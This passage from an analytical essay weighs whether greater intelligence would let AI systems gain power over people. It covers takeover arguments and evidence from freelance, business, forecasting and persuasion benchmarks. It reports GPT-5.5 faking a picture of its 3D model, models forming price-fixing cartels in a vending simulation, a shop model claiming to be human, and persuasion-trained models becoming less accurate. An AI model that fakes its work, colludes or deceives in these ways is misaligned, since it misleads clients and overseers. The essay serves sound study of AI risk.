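| 2 times | 0.38 | 14% |
| 5 times | 0.71 | 51% |
| 10 times | 0.90 | 81% |

The effect of intelligence is the same in every row, and only the spread changes. This is the correction for range restriction again, applied to all living people instead of one firm's employees. A 4% share of variance therefore shows that people differ little in intelligence relative to how much they differ in everything else that matters for success, not that intelligence has little effect.

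The calculation assumes that only the spread in intelligence grows. If machines and people also differed five times as widely in money, legal rights, social skill and luck, the correlation would stay at 0.20. The table shows why a weak correlation among people is poor evidence about machines, but it doesn't show that the correlation would be strong if machines were included.

### The same line carried too far

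The slope that gives a correlation of 0.71 can also make a far more intelligent mind look harmless. At 0.2 SD of success per SD of intelligence, a mind 10 SDs above the human mean in intelligence would average only 2 SDs above it in success, which is about the top 2% of people. Swedish members of parliament average 4.1 SDs above the mean in political success, on the earlier assumption that everyone competes for a seat. To match them, a mind would have to be more than 20 SDs above the mean in intelligence.

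The answer also changes greatly with the estimate one extends:

| Estimate | Income of someone 1 SD above the mean | Income of a mind 10 SDs above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.2, SD of log income 0.8 | 17% more than typical | 5 times typical |
| 2.5% more permanent income per IQ point | 45% more than typical | 41 times typical |

If a typical income is $50,000, the more intelligent mind would earn about $250,000 a year under the first estimate and about $2 million under the second. Both estimates are reasonable for people, but they are not forecasts for machines.

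One reason is that IQ ranks people against each other. An IQ of 250 is ten SDs above the mean, which only about one person in 10²³ would reach, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. No test could have norms for such a score, so nobody can say what a mind with an IQ of 250 could do.

The returns to intelligence may also change outside the range where anyone has measured them. Grace's examples of tasks with little room for improvement include tic-tac-toe, where nobody can beat perfect play, and designing forks, which she thinks are already about 95% as good as they can be. Where most tasks are like this, extra intelligence would bring smaller returns.

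She also gives an example that points the other way. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity can't solve it either, however many mathematicians it employs. The first AI system to do so would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would solve a problem that all of civilisation could not. For problems like this, a small improvement beyond the human range could matter more than a large one within it.

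Finally, the straight line applies to someone who is 10 SDs above average in intelligence and average in everything else. Such a person would still have one body, ordinary working hours and the legal rights of a citizen. An AI system would differ from people in all of these respects, and the human data do not measure the combined effect of these differences.

### The chess rejoinder

Grace uses her chess example to answer the argument that the human range is narrow. About 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, and computers took decades to cross that gap, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997.

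This is a fair answer to anyone who expects machines to pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability almost at once. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about brains, because a small difference in design can produce a large difference in performance. Performance is a better measure than design for questions about power.

But much of the range in chess comes from practice. Champions have studied the game for many years, and some of the worst players have barely learned the rules. So the 2,000 points overstate how much people differ in the ability to learn chess, which is closer to what an intelligence test measures.

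The human range also doesn't limit what lies above it. Rating lists put the best chess engines roughly 800 points above the best people, though the comparison is rough because engines and people mostly play in separate pools. If we add those 800 points to Grace's figures, human players cover between 36% and 63% of the distance from random moves to the best engine. Yet with an 800-point gap, the engine should score about 100 times as much as the world champion when they play each other. People can differ widely in skill and still have almost no chance against something moderately better than the best of them.

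Chess players start with equal pieces, which favours the more skilful player. A strong human player who began with an extra queen could beat an engine that would otherwise win nearly every game. Grace's broader point is that money, allies and social standing can outweigh intelligence. These advantages are like the extra queen, and the size of the human range does not affect the point.

### Whether minds fit on a single line

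Yudkowsky's drawing and the 10-SD calculation both put people and machines on one scale. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such scale exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. In their view, there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores.

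Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", with some abilities far above people's and others far below. AI also makes strange mistakes. For example, an image-recognition program may mislabel a picture that researchers have altered too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to an optical illusion, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

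They make the same point about test scores. People with high IQ scores tend to have many other abilities, but a machine with a high score may not. We therefore can't use the correlation between test scores and income to predict what such a machine would achieve. This weakens Barak and Edelman's use of the Swedish data and, equally, any prediction that machines will take control because they are higher on the same scale.

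Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that one scale can rank different kinds of minds. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, answers them with a 2017 parody proof that no machine can be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size is also hard to define when a snake can be 40 feet long and six inches wide. Likewise, Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

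Which side is right depends on whether one mind scores higher on every ability. Suppose a person scores 100 on each of two abilities, while a machine scores 1,000 on the first and 20 on the second. The machine has the higher weighted average if the first ability counts for more than about 8% of the total, and the person has it otherwise. If the machine scored above 100 on both, it would have the higher average however the abilities were weighted. The jumbo jet and the tree shrew are cases of the second kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a case of the first kind for as long as its design differs from ours.

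To gain power, a machine would only need to be better than people at what a particular contest requires. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that, under some definitions, an AI can be radically unlike people and still be compared with them on dimensions such as planning or scientific ability. Those comparisons are more useful here than an overall score.

The abilities AI lacks may be among those that leaders need. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) attribute AI's uneven abilities to brain functions that are hard to infer from people's behaviour, and so hard to learn by imitation. They list social reasoning, emotional intelligence, lifelong learning and awareness of one's own thinking, among others. They propose filling the gaps with new training data, such as eye movements and recordings of people thinking aloud. If that works, the unevenness may be temporary.

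### Whether people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting and persuasion is different, because it concerns how much better anyone could get at them. The AI Futures Project accepts that some errors are unavoidable, but sees no reason why the best people today should already be at the limit. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified a small group of amateurs who did better, and then found ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better still.

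The group adds that the best person in a village of 100 is usually less skilled than the best in a city of a million, who is less skilled than the best in the world. If skill is normally distributed, the three would be about 2.5, 4.9 and 6.4 SDs above the mean. Going from village to city multiplies the population by 10,000 and adds 2.4 SDs, while going from city to world multiplies it by about 8,000 and adds only 1.5. The second gain is smaller because extreme skill is rare, not because skill has reached a ceiling.

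That makes it unlikely that today's best forecaster is the best possible, but it doesn't show how much a better one would gain. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may have only a little room for improvement. It sees much more room in a field such as energy generation.

### Copies, speed and legal standing

An AI system could also have advantages that have nothing to do with a higher IQ. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to surpass people, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

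- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

Bostrom wrote that a system could surpass human minds by thinking faster, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. Only the last resembles the difference between a person with an IQ of 100 and one with an IQ of 130. He expected digital minds to have the other advantages too. Their components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, and their owners can copy them at will. Copies could share goals and perhaps memories, so they would find it easier than people do to work together.

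A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A system with the ability of an ordinary engineer that worked ten times as fast, without stopping, would do nearly 44 years of work in one year. Ten thousand copies would do the work of about 438,000 people, more than four times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, without any increase in IQ. Human careers offer no evidence about this kind of advantage, because people can't be copied.

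These numbers overstate the gain wherever the work has to wait for experiments or for other people. Faster workers and more workers are also not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately are only a little quicker than one.

Copies may also make the same mistakes. If n advisers are equally accurate and their errors correlate at ρ, the typical error of their average, as a share of one adviser's error, is

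√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Suppose the errors of different people correlate at 0.2 and the errors of copies of one mind correlate at 0.8. Averaging the opinions of ten people cuts the error to 53% of one person's, but averaging the opinions of 10,000 copies cuts it only to 89% of one copy's. Copying a mind therefore increases the supply of labour much more reliably than it improves judgement.

On the other side, AI systems lack the property and legal rights that even an unsuccessful person has, and Grace adds that employers have reason to distrust them. A system whose goals differ slightly from its employer's does slightly worse work, and even one with the right goals is worth less if nobody can verify them. Still, a system could gain influence without being paid, for example by writing advertisements that also promote its own aims. A persuasive system might also persuade people to give it more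 legal rights.

Grace also thinks AI tools raise the human performance that an independent AI system has to beat. A system that makes art on its own would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 who used AI. She expects independent systems to have the clearest advantage in quick, frequent tasks, much as mental arithmetic helps a shopper more than someone choosing a mortgage, who has time to find a calculator. One of her readers replied that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems should outperform a person working with one AI system. That doesn't follow if the person contributes something the second system lacks, such as the authority to sign a contract.

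Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, avoid the question of how powerful a slightly superhuman system would be. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems, partly because competition makes goals harder to achieve. For example, once one party has AI that helps it win elections, its rival needs AI that can beat it. They expect these systems will eventually be able to overpower humanity. On this view, weak returns to a small advantage in intelligence would delay the danger but not remove it.

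A reader objected that the level of ability needed to take over also rises, because people learn to control AI and can use some systems to restrain others. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful over the centuries, yet no single soldier can conquer a country. The reader also asked why AI systems would revolt if continuing to work for people in a market economy served their interests better. One of the two authors agreed that their response to the third part of Grace's case, on whether AI could overpower humanity, did not address this well.

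He was still worried for two reasons. If AI improved very quickly, institutions might not have time to adapt. Even if it improved slowly and no one ever noticed a system breaking the law, people might own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they wanted from it.

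## What AI systems earn, forecast and persuade so far

When Barak and Edelman made their case in 2022, they had to argue from human careers because AI systems could do very little paid work. Researchers can now compare how much weaker and stronger models earn, how well they predict events and how many opinions they change. Researchers can do this without an IQ scale, but the comparisons don't isolate intelligence, because newer models often have more knowledge and better tools as well as better reasoning.

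### Freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents (models that operate software and carry out many steps on their own) on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects come from 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI, which helped create the test, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. A few large jobs raise the average price to about $580.

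An agent receives the client's brief and files and does the whole project. Human judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with later ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Successful projects out of 240 | Success rate |
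|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 99 | 41.3% |

With 240 projects, the margin of error on the last figure is about six points. Fable 5.2's lead is therefore clear, but the order of the three models just below it could be due to chance.

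Better tools account for some of the rise. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it met the brief. Fable 5 still succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, which had the same help but a smaller budget.

The rise is also steep because clients don't pay for work that is almost good enough. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies between projects along a bell curve, and clients accept anything above a fixed bar. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agent's average work is 1.96 SDs below the bar, and at 41.3% it is 0.22 SD below. An improvement of about 1.7 SDs has therefore multiplied the successes by more than 16. A second improvement of the same size would raise the rate to about 94%, only a little more than double. The income gained from extra ability depends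 heavily on how close the work already is to what buyers want.

Successful projects don't guarantee a profit. The Center for AI Safety set a budget of up to $150 per project for Fable 5. If every project had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, well above the average price of $580. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $360 on the same budget.

Someone also has to check the AI's work for failures. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D bathroom model, and catching this required opening the 3D model.

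Any profit goes to whoever runs the agent, and the agent gains no standing, so the index measures what a more capable system is worth to its owner. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A human freelancer also has to find clients and agree on a price.

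Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well at this kind of work but had doubts about it running the company. A client can judge each project on its merits soon after delivery.

### Running a business

Running a shop resembles a chief executive's job in that this week's prices and orders affect next month's sales. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, staff in the first phase talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the model once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

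The shop was profitable by December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits stronger models and new tools, but reports that people could still manipulate the shopkeeper and that legal problems remained. Because Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the profit.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model sets prices, manages stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs, which built the test, calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, far more than the models of late 2025 earned.

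In a later version, three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The $63,000 target doesn't apply here because the models were taking customers from one another. The models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

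Success at freelance work may not carry over to business. Claude Fable 5 nearly doubled its predecessor's success rate on the freelance projects. But *Andon Labs*, Distill Intelligence's page of news about that company, reports that the model underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. One disappointing result is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern Barak and Edelman expected.

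Trials in real businesses have also had mixed results. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before GPT replaced it. A human owner could have kept the café after that loss, but Gemini held the job only as long as the people in charge allowed. These trials therefore test whether a model can manage a business, not whether it could gain or keep control of one.

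### Forecasting

Forecasting contests measure judgement more directly. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A score of −20 means that p is about 82% of q. If the professionals had given the outcome a 60% chance, for example, the bots would have given it 49%.

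Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in each season:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots showed no clear progress until mid-2025 and then caught up within a year. The summer result is a statistical tie, but Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be several points better than the other.

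Four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, even though one of so many bots should have had a good chance of coming first by luck. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse.

AI systems have also come close to the best human forecasters in other contests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI system came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by late August. They finished that contest first and second. But each contest has only about 50 questions, so luck can strongly affect the rankings.

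The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute tested them only once, in 2024, and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It applies less to the Metaculus series, in which people and bots answer the same questions at the same time.

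Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people. The Metaculus results so far are consistent with that, but also with bots being about to overtake people. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to tell which is right.

Comparing forecasters with market prices is another way to look for a ceiling. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. The prices may have been near the limit of what anyone can know, or the test may be too noisy to detect a small advantage.

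These contests don't test Barak and Edelman's claim about leaders very well, because leaders plan over years. The 297 questions in Metaculus' spring tournament were all due to resolve between January and May 2026. A fair test would need forecasts several years ahead, but a bot that makes a five-year forecast today will be long out of date by the time the outcome is known.

Leaders also need to know what will happen if they choose one policy instead of another. Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that AI had probably improved but was still behind the best people. These experts plan to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

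Even good forecasters can miss large changes. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and AI solved one in November.

### Long tasks and long plans

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on many tasks and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is that it doubles every 3.6 months. The time horizons of public models have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

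Barak and Edelman thought that the difficulty of training AI on long sequences of steps was a fundamental obstacle. The growth in time horizons is evidence against that. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a horizon of one hour means a 50% chance of failure per hour, and a horizon of 27 hours means a chance of only 2.5%. More generally, a model with a horizon of T hours completes a task of t hours with probability

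0.5^(t / T)

A system with a horizon of 27 hours would then have an 81% chance of finishing eight hours' work, but less than a 2% chance of finishing a month's work (160 hours). If the horizon keeps doubling at the current rate, it would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months.

A model that could write software for a year might not be able to plan for a company over the same period, because a strategy is harder to check than a program. METR found a similar gap in its newer tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations useful when models designed them. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

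Outside software, how long a task takes people may not be a good measure of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but current models cannot do.

The exact horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

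A more serious objection, from Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that real work is much messier than a benchmark. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he calculates that the task lengths projected from METR's data are 33 times those suggested by OpenAI's internal experience and 41 times those suggested by Google's. Because he uses extrapolated horizons, his comparison tests forecasts that rely on METR's trend more than it tests METR's measurements. A benchmark can still show that newer models are better while greatly overstating what they can do for an employer.

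### Persuasion

The best evidence on influence comes from experiments that measure people's opinions after a model has argued with them. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and co-workers tested whether larger models write more persuasive political messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of a model's size. This means that going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) adds about as much persuasiveness as going from one billion to 10 billion, so each extra billion adds a tenth as much on average.

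The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from staying coherent and on topic. Once a model can do that, making it bigger may add little to how persuasive a single message is. A conversation gives a model more opportunity to persuade, because it can answer objections.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 AI models persuade people in conversation, using 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27%. Both mattered more than model size or tailoring the argument to the individual. If an ordinary conversation moved opinions by ten points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would raise that to about 15.

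The trained models persuaded people largely by including more information in the conversation, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Recalling many facts quickly gives them an advantage over a human campaigner, but it is not the same as reasoning better.

Despite these results, more capable models may still persuade better than weaker ones, because size is only one source of capability and the models in both studies are older than almost all of those in the Remote Labor Index table. The results suggest that what a developer trains a model to do can matter more than its size. This loosely parallels the human data, in which people's scores for political skill are almost unrelated to their intelligence.

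Barak and Edelman's doubt was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder than changing an opinion in a survey. Survey participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a model and did not have to follow its advice afterwards. In Anthropic's shop, where money was at stake, the staff talked the model into a bad deal.
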